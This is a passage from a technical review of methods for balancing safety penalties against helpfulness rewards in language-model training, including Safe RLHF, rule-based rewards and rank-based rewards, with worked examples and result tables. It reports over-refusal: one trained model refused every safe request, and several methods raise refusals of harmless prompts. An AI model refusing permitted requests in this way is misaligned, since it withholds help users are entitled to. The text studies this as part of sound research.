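The labels so far measure general quality. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety. Its model takes a conversation and a written safety policy, and outputs the log-odds that the answer is safe under that policy. Safe and unsafe labels set the zero of this score, as they do in some cost models. The score could serve as the violation measure c.

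These labels don't show how serious a violation is, so Jiang and colleagues also use language models to write stricter and more lenient versions of a rule. They train the reward model to score the same answer as safer under the more lenient version, by at least a chosen margin. They keep a pair of rules only if an automatic classifier labels one as stricter with high confidence. People checked 100 of the retained pairs and agreed with the intended order of strictness for 85.

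Joint training with the added policies and ordered rules reduced the average calibration error of the probabilities from 0.056 to 0.017 on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and from 0.141 to 0.076 on CoSApien, whose policies the model had not seen. The probabilities are therefore less reliable under a new policy than under a familiar one, though still more reliable than those of the standard safety classifiers in the comparison.

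Jiang and colleagues also changed the policy without retraining the model. Under a strict rule, the model marked 84.3% of violating answers as unsafe. Deleting the rule reduced that share by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the rule with explicit permission reduced it by 70.8 points. A developer who relaxes a policy should therefore state the permission explicitly, because the model keeps applying much of a deleted rule.

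One reinforcement learning approach multiplies the helpfulness score by the probability of safety instead of subtracting a penalty. Suppose an unsafe answer has helpfulness 4 and safety 0.3, and a safe one has 2 and 0.9. The products are 1.2 and 1.8, so the safe answer wins. Multiplying both helpfulness scores by 1.6 scales both products equally, so the safe answer keeps its proportional lead without any λ. With an ordinary KL term, β would still need rescaling. But lowering both helpfulness scores by one makes both products 0.9. The ranking no longer depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores, but it does depend on their offset, so the method needs a score with a real zero, which same-prompt comparisons can't supply.

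With one of the researchers' two training methods, their reward model gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness under every policy tested. The language models trained with it were more helpful but in every case less safe than those trained with an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge. The researchers didn't study whether language models learn to exploit the policy's wording.

### When annotators, guidelines or judges change

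The proofs about rejections, thresholds and margins show that a single set of rewards fits the labels when the labelling process is fixed and the data are plentiful. A retrain may change that process, for example by using a new annotation team. If the new annotators are stricter and raise C(x) by 0.5 on every prompt, all rewards on the reject-option scale fall by 0.5, even though the proof still holds for the new labels. Similarly, new raters who avoid ones and fives would compress a rating scale.

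Changes in guidelines are harder to correct for because they seldom affect all prompts equally. For example, if annotators who used to reject only unhelpful answers are told to reject dangerous ones too, the reward's zero point shifts on dangerous prompts but not on others. Keeping the old λ then penalizes some of the harm twice. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately would keep harm out of the helpfulness score. Giving the reward model the guidelines as input also helps, because the model can then adjust its scores when the guidelines change.

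A developer who stores an AI judge's weights and instructions can apply nearly the same standard years later, which is an advantage over human judges. Fang and colleagues used judges with downloadable weights and ran the DeepSeek models at a temperature of zero, which turns off random sampling. A stored judge will repeat its old mistakes, though, and it may be less reliable on answers unlike those it was built to assess. A judge available only as an online service can change or disappear.

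None of these works changed the annotators, guidelines or judge between two reward models and then compared the models' zeros or margins. A developer could run a basic version of that test before retraining by having the old and new annotators label the same answers. Suppose each team accepts or rejects 300 answers, one at a time, and the old team accepts 60%. If the teams' judgements are independent, the difference between their log-odds of acceptance has a standard error of about 0.17. A drop of 0.5 in the log-odds would lower acceptance to about 48% and would be about three standard errors, large enough to detect. To check the unit as well, the developer would need both teams to rate the answers, and could then compare the spread of their ratings separately for dangerous, borderline and ordinary prompts.

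## Refitting the penalty or setting it by a constraint

Absolute labels are meant to keep a reward's units the same across retrains. A developer can instead let the units change and choose the penalty again each time. The developer can fit the penalty to answers whose correct order is already known, or set a limit on harm and let training find the λ that meets it.

### Fitting a safety reward to ranked answers

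A team at OpenAI took the fitting approach in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. They added a safety reward built from written rules. The rules say which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which, such as messages about self-harm, call for a gentler refusal. The method has four steps:

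1. The developers break the rules into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content.
2. A grader, itself a language model, gives each proposition a probability between 0 and 1. The developers also combine these into probabilities for five classes of answer, from ideal to disallowed.
3. For each prompt, a language model writes four answers of known rank. If the model should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content.
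4. The developers fit a weight for each probability so that the total reward puts the answers in the right order.

If φ_1 to φ_N are the probabilities and w_1 to w_N the weights, the total is

R_total = R_rm + w_1φ_1 + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score. For every pair of answers with a known order, the fit tries to reduce

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This hinge loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Each kind of request has only 18 to 23 weights, so the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each kind were enough. This method needs only the new reward model and the ranked answers, whereas converting an old λ through anchors requires the old reward model's scores.

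A developer can check the result before using it to train a language model. With the largest grader, a flawed answer outranked the ideal one in 0.3% of held-out comparisons on requests the model should briefly refuse, and in 1.5% on requests it should answer. With the smallest grader, the rate on requests it should answer was 33%.

### The required margin has a unit too

The 1 in the hinge loss is one point on the reward model's own scale. In the invented dangerous request, the unsafe answer scored 2.0 higher than the refusal. Putting the refusal 1.0 ahead requires a penalty of 3.0, which happens to be the original λ. If retraining widens that gap to 3.2, refitting raises the penalty to 4.2, whereas the rescaling rule gives 4.8.

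With β still at 0.5, the exponent for the unsafe answer is (3.2 − 4.2)/0.5 = −2, the same as before, so refitting has restored the old behaviour on this prompt. But on ordinary prompts, reward differences now count 1.6 times as much relative to the KL penalty. If the developer corrects that by raising β to 0.8, the exponent for the unsafe answer becomes −1.25, and compliance rises from 3.3% to 6.7%. To keep behaviour steady on both kinds of prompt, the developer must also multiply the required margin by 1.6, which requires measuring how much the reward scale has stretched. Defining the margin as a fixed share of the new reward model's spread would scale it automatically.

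The fitted penalty also depends on which unsafe answers are in the data. If three unsafe answers score 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 above their refusals, a shared penalty of 3.0 is enough for all three, and the largest gap determines its size. An unsafe answer that scores 3.5 above its refusal would still score higher after the penalty. Training tends to produce such answers, and the four written in advance for each prompt may not include one.

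### Fitted and hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with weights they chose by hand. The hand-set version gave an ideal answer 1 point and a disallowed one −1, with the other classes in between. In another run, they multiplied all of these by ten. The table shows the results for their medium-sized language model. In the appendix table with these figures, the headings for the two safety measures appear to be swapped, so the columns here follow the paper's text and main results.

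| Safety reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| None, but human safety comparisons in the reward model | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Multiplying the weights by ten raised refusals of safe requests only from 9.7% to 12.3%. The effect was probably small because the rules also reward answering safe requests, so the larger weights strengthened both incentives. A plain safety penalty includes no reward for answering to offset it. The style of the refusals changed far more than their frequency. Under the smaller weights, an ideal refusal scored only 0.67 points higher than a slightly flawed one, apparently too little to outweigh differences in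 how the reward model scored style.

The paper's most useful evidence about retraining comes from combining the rules with three reward models: one trained only on helpfulness, one also trained on human safety comparisons, and one trained with outdated safety data. The researchers scored each language model by the harmonic mean of the two safety measures. The scores were 89.9%, 85.7% and 87.7% without the rules, and 94.1%, 93.9% and 94.2% with them. Adding the rules therefore gave almost the same balance with three quite different reward models. However, the starting language models also differed, and the paper doesn't report the reward models' scales, so it's unclear how large a change in scale the method had to handle.

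Another run dropped the reward model's score on safety-related prompts and used only the rules. The language model avoided disallowed content in 94.1% of answers and answered 91.3% of safe requests without refusing, only slightly worse than with both rewards. On those prompts, increasing the reward model's scale can't make it outweigh the safety reward, although β still has to suit the scale of the rule-based reward.

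In human evaluations of a larger language model trained with fitted rules, 97.3% of its answers contained nothing disallowed, and it didn't refuse 97.0% of safe requests. For the model trained on human safety comparisons, the figures were 100% and 84.7%.

### A data imbalance that favoured refusals

That human-data model was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the test set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the comparisons. Annotators had ranked several answers to each prompt, but only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal ranked low, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad examples. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, yet the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers.

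The researchers discovered the fault only after a full training run. They fixed it by replacing one of the poorer answers to each safe request with a stock refusal from a set of about 50.

The reward model lacked enough margin between helping and refusing on harmless prompts, so correcting λ wouldn't have helped. A check on the average margin would probably have missed this fault, because nearly all the margins came from other data. A hinge fit can detect it, because an ideal answer that barely outscores a refusal violates the required margin and the fit adds weight against refusing. Even on the corrected reward model, adding the fitted rules raised the share of safe requests not refused from 75.3% to 91.7%, while the share of answers with disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

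### A limit on average cost

With a constraint, the developer specifies an outcome and leaves λ to the training process. *Safe RLHF*, by a team at Peking University, is the usual starting point. Its cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is more harmful, and also from a safe or unsafe label on each answer. For an answer with cost C, the label adds

−log σ(s·C)

to the loss, where s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. An unsafe answer should come out as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer as less harmful. The labels therefore give the cost a zero point.

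The researchers first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every answer. They then relax it to a limit on the average cost, which a training algorithm can handle. During training they keep a moving average of the cost and update λ by

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed. While the average exceeds the limit, λ grows and the penalty gets stronger. Once the average falls below the limit, λ shrinks, so training doesn't keep buying safety at the expense of helpfulness.

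This makes λ follow the scale of the reward. The next table uses the dangerous request again, with compliance limited to 3.3%. It shows the λ that meets this limit after retraining and how that λ affects the question about medicine doses.

| Reward margins | β | λ that meets the limit | Factor on the odds of the unsafe answer | Factor on the odds of the helpful medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
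| Original | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Stretched by 1.6 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.14 | 9.8 |
| Stretched by 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Halved | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 3.3 |

Setting λ by the constraint limits the unsafe answer in every row, but it doesn't correct β. When the margins halve, a fixed λ lowers the medical answer's factor to 0.74. The factor is higher under the constraint, but it recovers fully only if the developer also halves β.

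The adjustment also takes time. With α at 0.04 and an average cost one point over the limit, λ needs about ten updates to climb from 1.0 to 1.6. Until then, the model trains under too weak a penalty.

The team compared adaptive λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive method. The comparison covered a single round with one reward model, so it doesn't test ways of keeping λ calibrated across several.

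The full experiment retrained the reward and cost models on new data in three rounds. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% for the starting model to 2.45% after the third round, while helpfulness improved. This is one of the few published cases in which a penalty kept working through several retrains. But the researchers also reset the starting λ each round, changed α after the first round, and added prompts from people trying to break the model. No run kept λ fixed through all three rounds, so the benefit of adapting it after a retrain remains unmeasured. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update rule for models that take images as well as text.

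### What the limit depends on

Adaptive λ moves the calibration problem from the reward model to the cost model, because the limit is a number of cost points.

*Safe RLHF* set its cost limit to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. If the safe and unsafe labels alone set the scale, a cost of −3 means a 4.7% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe. If retraining multiplies all costs by 1.6, an answer that now scores −3 would have scored −1.9 before, which corresponds to a 13% chance, so the same limit is much looser. If retraining instead halves all costs, an answer must have scored −6 or lower before to meet the limit, which corresponds to a chance of at most 0.25%. λ would then keep rising, and the model would probably start refusing harmless requests.

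A cost limit of zero avoids the scale problem, because multiplying every cost by the same positive factor doesn't change whether the average is above or below zero. The limit still depends on where the cost model places zero, which would shift with stricter annotators or a different balance between labels and comparisons in the loss.

Averaging also lets a model meet a limit of zero while giving unsafe answers 20% of the time, since eight answers with a cost of −3 and two with a cost of +6 average −1.2. A retrained model can likewise give less safe answers to one type of prompt and still meet the limit, as long as its answers to other prompts become safer. Separate limits for dangerous, borderline and ordinary requests, each with its own λ, would prevent that trade-off between types. If a rule check gave each answer a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the limit would be a violation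 rate, which needs no conversion as long as the rule and the mix of prompts stay the same.

### A fixed penalty that switches off

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects to both parts of this design. It argues that comparisons can corrupt the cost model's zero point, and that an adaptive λ is unstable and meets the cost limit only on average over training.

In their example about the zero, one answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank another safe answer as more harmful. The comparisons push the second answer's cost up, and its safe label pushes it down. Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs, so the example has ten comparisons and only five labels. The best-fitting cost for the second answer is then about +0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

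This count doesn't match the loss in *Safe RLHF*, where every comparison comes with the labels of both its answers. Labels and comparisons therefore grow together. With one label term per comparison, the second answer's cost settles where

σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C),

so C is −0.45, halfway between the safest answer and zero. Comparisons do pull safe answers towards the border, but in this example they don't push them across it.

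The team's measurements are harder to dismiss. On 1,000 held-out examples from the *Safe RLHF* data, the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, whereas the original researchers reported about 86% for a cost model trained on all three rounds. Neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is a misplaced zero, the border between safe and unsafe answers, since moving it would not change how the answers are ranked.

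*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Trained on the same data, this classifier was right on 444 of the safe answers and 526 of the unsafe ones. The method also replaces adaptive λ with a fixed one. Training maximises

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d),

so the penalty applies only while a batch of answers exceeds the limit d.

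The researchers trained a language model with each combination of cost model and penalty. People then judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of attempts to obtain harmful content.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed λ with cut-off | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% |
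| Classifier | Fixed λ with cut-off | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and combining them produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from its training data, which included about 200 prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench. None of the runs changed the reward model, so the table doesn't show which penalty would hold up better after retraining it.

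### The guarantee and its missing maximum

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy under this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit.

The argument for the cost bound compares a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε with one that stays within it. The first has an objective below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. The second incurs no penalty, so its objective is its average reward. If that average isn't negative, the first policy can't be the best one. But the theorem's own assumption allows negative rewards, and then the same argument requires a λ of 2R_max/ε. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty used in training.

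A more serious difficulty is that a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural maximum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that the algorithm does not use R_max, and it sets λ to 20 after trying several values. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a λ of 20 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the limit by no more than 0.5. With costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5, every answer could be unsafe and still meet that guarantee. If a retrain stretches the rewards by a factor of 1.6, the bound loosens to 0.8.

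A developer could cap the reward at 1 with a sigmoid, as PAR does. A λ of 20 would then give an ε of 0.05 whatever the range of the raw scores, but the training signal among high-scoring answers would be weak, as it is in PAR.

There is a better theoretical reason to expect a fixed λ with a cut-off to tolerate changes in scale. When the objective includes the KL penalty, any fixed λ at or above the value adaptive training would settle on gives the same optimum, because the penalty is zero once the policy meets the limit. In the dangerous-request example, meeting the limit requires a λ of 3.0 at first and 4.2 after the stretch. A fixed λ of 20 is large enough for both, and with β unchanged it would remain so until the margins had stretched by a factor of 9.5.

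Real training doesn't follow this optimum exactly. In the team's tests, λ values between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts unsafe. A λ of 30 made every answer safe but pushed many into the low-reward region, including safe and potentially useful ones. A likely reason is that each update made while the penalty is active weights cost so heavily that the model overshoots the limit before the penalty switches off.

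These tests also suggest how much drift in reward scale the method can tolerate. If a retrain doubles the reward margins, a λ of 20 is equivalent to 10 in the old units, the top of the range that was too weak. If the margins shrink by a third, it is equivalent to 30, which was too strong. The comparison is rough because the researchers varied λ during the weaker run and kept it constant in the stronger one. Even so, the working range appears far narrower than the theory implies.

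### Confidence levels and limits at sampling time

An average cost measured on a sample can fall below the limit by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. The high-confidence method requires the model to meet the limit with a probability the developer chooses.

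Suppose 1,000 fresh answers have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 0.095, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound is about −0.04, and the model meets a cost limit of zero. With only 500 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about +0.02 and the model would fail. This test guards against sampling error, but it can't detect that a new cost model's zero point has shifted by half a point, because it assumes the cost model's scores are correct.

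Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the constraint without training the language model at all. They use r − λc to choose among answers sampled from a frozen model, and find λ in advance on a small calibration set. With τ as the cost limit, they minimise

g(λ) = β · average over prompts of log(average over answers of exp((r − λc)/β)) + λτ.

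The slope of g at a given λ equals τ minus the average cost the policy would have at that λ. The slope never decreases as λ grows, because its rate of change is the variance of the cost divided by β. The right λ is therefore where the slope crosses zero, and a binary search finds it quickly.

This is attractive after a retrain. A developer can store the sampled answers, score them with the new reward and cost models, and compute a new λ without a training run. The result could also serve as a starting value for adaptive training, which would shorten the period when the penalty is too weak. The method has three weak points:

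- The limit τ is still in the cost model's units, and the analysis assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded.
- The search covers values of λ from zero up to a chosen maximum, in reward points. If the reward scale stretches far enough, the λ that meets the limit lies outside the range.
- On a prompt where every sampled answer is equally unsafe, no λ changes the estimated cost.

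Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and the prompts used in deployment. They report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness across several sampling methods. The best results came from ranking complete answers, the case where their theory applies directly. λ is only a heuristic for methods that steer the choice of each token.

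*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tried a similar selection with its own penalty, taking the best of ten answers to each of 80 prompts. Experts judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 for *Safe RLHF*. Selecting from a finite set also removes the difficulty with R_max, because the rewards of all ten answers are known. A developer can divide the range of those rewards by ε to get a λ that is certainly large enough for that prompt.

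### What a fixed audit set cannot certify

Developers usually check a new penalty on stored prompts and answers before they train with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no such check is sufficient for a closely related task, which is removing an unwanted preference from a reward model. Suppose a reward model favours long answers, and a developer subtracts the part of the reward that tracks length. On an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers, the preference for length is gone. After training on the corrected reward, the language model may still turn out in different ways:

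- Its true quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes.
- Its quality improves, but another unwanted feature, such as overconfidence, changes as well.
- Its quality stays the same or falls, and another unwanted feature changes. The researchers call this bias substitution.
- Its quality falls although no other unwanted feature changes, because the correction removed something useful.

The proof uses four starting language models and keeps everything else the same, including the reward model, the correction, the audit set and β. Every possible score on the audit set is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Yet after training, each starting model leads to a different one of the four outcomes.

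A simple case shows why. Suppose the features of a starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Lowering the weight on length by w then changes the trained model's average confidence by

−w · Cov(length, confidence) / β,

where the covariance is among the starting model's own answers. If w/β is 1 and the covariance is −0.3, confidence rises by 0.3. If the covariance is +0.3, it falls by the same amount. The audit set contains other answers, so it can't reveal which will happen.

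Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a wider set of measurements is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The developer has to train one model with the correction and one without, then compare their answers on true quality and each of the other unwanted features.

They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, with a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those at λ = 8.

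| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words.

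They also re-tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation across all answers also included differences between prompts, which don't affect training.

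None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that the correction had removed the bias without introducing another. Twelve showed that the trained model improved, but they did not measure the other features that the correction could have changed.

A safety penalty also subtracts a measured feature from the reward, so the same gap between audit and training probably applies, although the experiment didn't test a safety penalty. Because ranking tests also miss changes in scale, Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the reward's scale before and after any correction. They also advise trying the new reward on at least two different starting models, with a short training run or by selecting the best of several samples, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers. For a safety penalty, a developer would also measure the rates of unsafe answers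 and of refusals on harmless requests, though these checks would still cover only the features measured.

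## Ranks, gates and limits on policy change

Anchors, absolute labels and constraints are all meant to keep reward and penalty in proportion when the size of a reward point changes. A developer can instead drop reward points, use the reward model only to rank answers, and apply the penalty to that ranking. Other methods count quality only after an answer passes a safety test, or limit how much each goal can change the language model.

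### Replacing the reward with a rank

To turn rewards into ranks, a developer samples K answers to each prompt from the starting model and stores them as references. The rank u of a new answer is the share of those references that it outscores, with ties counting half, so u lies between 0 and 1.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) proves that this rank stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the reward. If m is such a change, m(r_A) exceeds m(r_B) exactly when r_A exceeds r_B, so every comparison with a reference has the same result. The change can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each prompt has its own references. Ranks therefore remove prompt offsets, a common stretch, a stretch that affects dangerous requests more than medical questions, and a curved change of scale. PAR, which averages a sigmoid of the margin over its references, removes only the offsets.

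Suppose that in the dangerous-request example the refusal has a rank of 0.5 and the unsafe answer 0.9. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the exponent is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.1 = −2, which gives the same factor as before, 0.14. If a retrain multiplies every margin by 1.6, both ranks stay the same and neither λ nor β needs correcting. On the question about medicine doses, suppose the helpful answer has a rank of 0.8 and a violation of 0.3, and the refusal has a rank of 0.5. The exponent is then (0.3 − 0.18)/0.1 = 1.2 and the factor is 3.3, also unchanged.

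The KL coefficient β also has the same effect when the reward model changes. If no two answers have equal rewards, the ranks of the starting model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under any reward model. Without a safety penalty, the optimal trained model at β = 0.1 therefore always has a 90% win rate against the starting model and a KL divergence of 1.30 from it.

After retraining the reward model, the developer has to rescore the same stored references with it, because replacing them with better answers would lower every rank.

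### A penalty that no gain in quality can offset

Ranks have a ceiling, as PAR's rewards do, so a developer can choose a λ that always outweighs quality. Let c be 1 if an answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so that an answer with rank u has a total score of u − λc. If λ is greater than 1, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one, because safe answers score at least 0 and unsafe ones score at most 1 − λ, which is negative.

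The proof uses only the range of u, so it holds after any retraining, even if it reorders the answers. If the retraining preserves the order, the totals don't change.

The same argument limits how often the trained model breaks the rule. At the optimum, each answer's weight is its probability under the starting model times exp((u − λc)/β). For unsafe answers the multiplier is at most exp((1 − λ)/β), and for safe ones it is at least 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by at most

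exp((1 − λ)/β).

With λ = 1.2 and β = 0.1, this is exp(−2), or 0.14. A model that initially complied with a dangerous request 20% of the time would end up complying at most 3.3% of the time, whatever the reward model. To cap the factor at another value f, the developer sets λ to 1 + β·log(1/f). The actual rate is usually much lower than the cap, because the cap assumes the worst case, in which unsafe answers are perfectly written and safe ones are terrible. In the example, where the unsafe answer leads by only 0.4, the factor is 0.0003.

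This guarantee depends on the rule check being correct and on training getting close to the optimum. It also weakens when c is a graded score, because a safe answer is certain to win only if the two violations differ by more than 1/λ. Graded scores can also push the model towards refusing harmless prompts. With λ = 1.2, the helpful medical answer loses 0.36 for its violation of 0.3, which is more than its lead of 0.3 over the refusal. Its factor drops from 3.3 to 0.55, whereas a yes-or-no check that passes the answer would give 20.

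### Ranking before subtracting the penalty

The developer has to rank the answers by r before subtracting the penalty. If the answers are ranked by r − λc instead, their order depends on the reward scale. Stretching the rewards enough to lift the unsafe answer's total above the refusal's also reverses their ranks, and the developer can't tell from the ranks that the penalty has failed.

A judge that weighs helpfulness and harm together in one verdict creates a similar problem. The trade-off is then built into the judge, so the developer can't adjust it with λ, and it can change whenever the developer replaces the judge.

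### Counting wins against fixed answers

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies ranks to generative reward models, which read two answers and write out a judgement of which is better. Earlier methods based the reward on the probability of the word that names the winner. But once the model has written out its reasoning, the verdict is nearly certain. In a related model that graded single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, which makes it hard to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

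Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) counts wins instead. For each prompt, the language model samples eight answers, and the judge compares each of them with eight fixed answers from a reference model, which the paper calls anchors. An answer earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats, so the reward runs from 0 to 0.8. In a second version, the judge compares the eight sampled answers with one another. Either version can repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict.

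The team trained judges with three and eight billion parameters on 40,500 human comparisons with written reasons. They then used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 prompts. The table shows results with the larger judge and a language model that reasons before it answers. SimPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, did better than DPO on these three tests.

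| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | WildBench score | MATH-500 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% | |
| SimPO | 31.2% | 50.3 | 40.4% | |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins among sampled answers | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
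| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

Extra judge queries don't explain the gain. With the smaller judge and as many queries as RRC, the probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 35.8% for anchors and 36.4% for competition among samples.

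Eight to 16 anchors gave most of the benefit. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many anchors were near-copies. The paper presents anchors as the version that needs less computation, but by its own formulas, with eight samples per prompt, eight anchors require 64 comparisons, while competition among the samples requires only 28. Anchors save comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as samples. The anchor runs were still faster, which the paper attributes to generating answers in advance, but that wouldn't reduce the number of comparisons.

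The experiments happen to include an example of a penalty that quality can't offset. Models that reasoned before answering also received 1 point for using the required format. The rank reward never exceeds 0.8, so a well-formatted answer always scored higher than a badly formatted one. In a separate test of the competition version, performance was stable when each win was worth between 0.05 and 0.5 points and declined above 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to amplified noise. But if wins were the only reward, GRPO would cancel out the value of a win, so another possible cause is that the format reward had become too small to matter.

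The experiment did not include a safety penalty or a switch to a retrained judge. Replacing the format check with a safety rule and repeating the run with a second judge would test both.

### Quantiles and win rates as training objectives

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use ranks, which they call quantile rewards, to solve a different problem. They want to train on stored answers, each with its own reward, without sampling new ones during training. That requires a value for the normalising sum Z, which is very hard to estimate when a few rare answers have huge rewards. For normally distributed rewards and a β of 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks fall evenly between 0 and 1, so Z has an exact value:

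Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Training then fits β·log(π/π_ref) to u − β·log Z for each answer separately. Values of β reportedly become comparable across tasks, whatever the original scale of the rewards.

The exact formula covers only functions of the rank. It would no longer hold with a safety penalty, because two answers with the same rank can differ in whether they break a rule. The developer would instead have to estimate Z from the references' ranks and violations, which is far easier than estimating it from raw rewards. With 100 references, a β of 0.1 and no penalty, the sampling error in Z would shift the training target by only about 0.02.

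Using ranks caused little or no loss of ordinary quality in these tests. The researchers trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones on AlpacaEval 2, adjusting for answer length. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, quantile rewards won 50.6% and 49.8% of comparisons on two training sets, against 49.2% and 47.0% for the best alternative. With a Mistral model, they tied with the best alternative on one set and were 0.4 points ahead on the other.

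Balashankar and colleagues prove that using the rank as the reward maximises the win rate against the starting model minus the usual KL penalty. With 100 references per prompt, their method balanced win rate and KL divergence better than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summaries. Replacing the rank u with −exp(−10u) concentrates training on the lowest-ranked answers. This raised harmlessness win rates by up to 5% against an attacker who samples several answers and keeps the worst. The transformed reward spans less than 1, so a penalty above 1 would still outweigh it.

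A developer can also optimise the win rate without counting wins. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, study objectives of the form

average of h(probability that the answer beats an opponent's answer),

where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability as it is, the objective is the win rate. If h converts it to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective is the ordinary reward minus a constant. The plain win rate keeps some strength of preference, since a 95% win counts for more than a 60% win, and it stays between 0 and 1, so a penalty above 1 outweighs it. However, these probabilities depend on the reward scale, so a smaller penalty can still lose its calibration.

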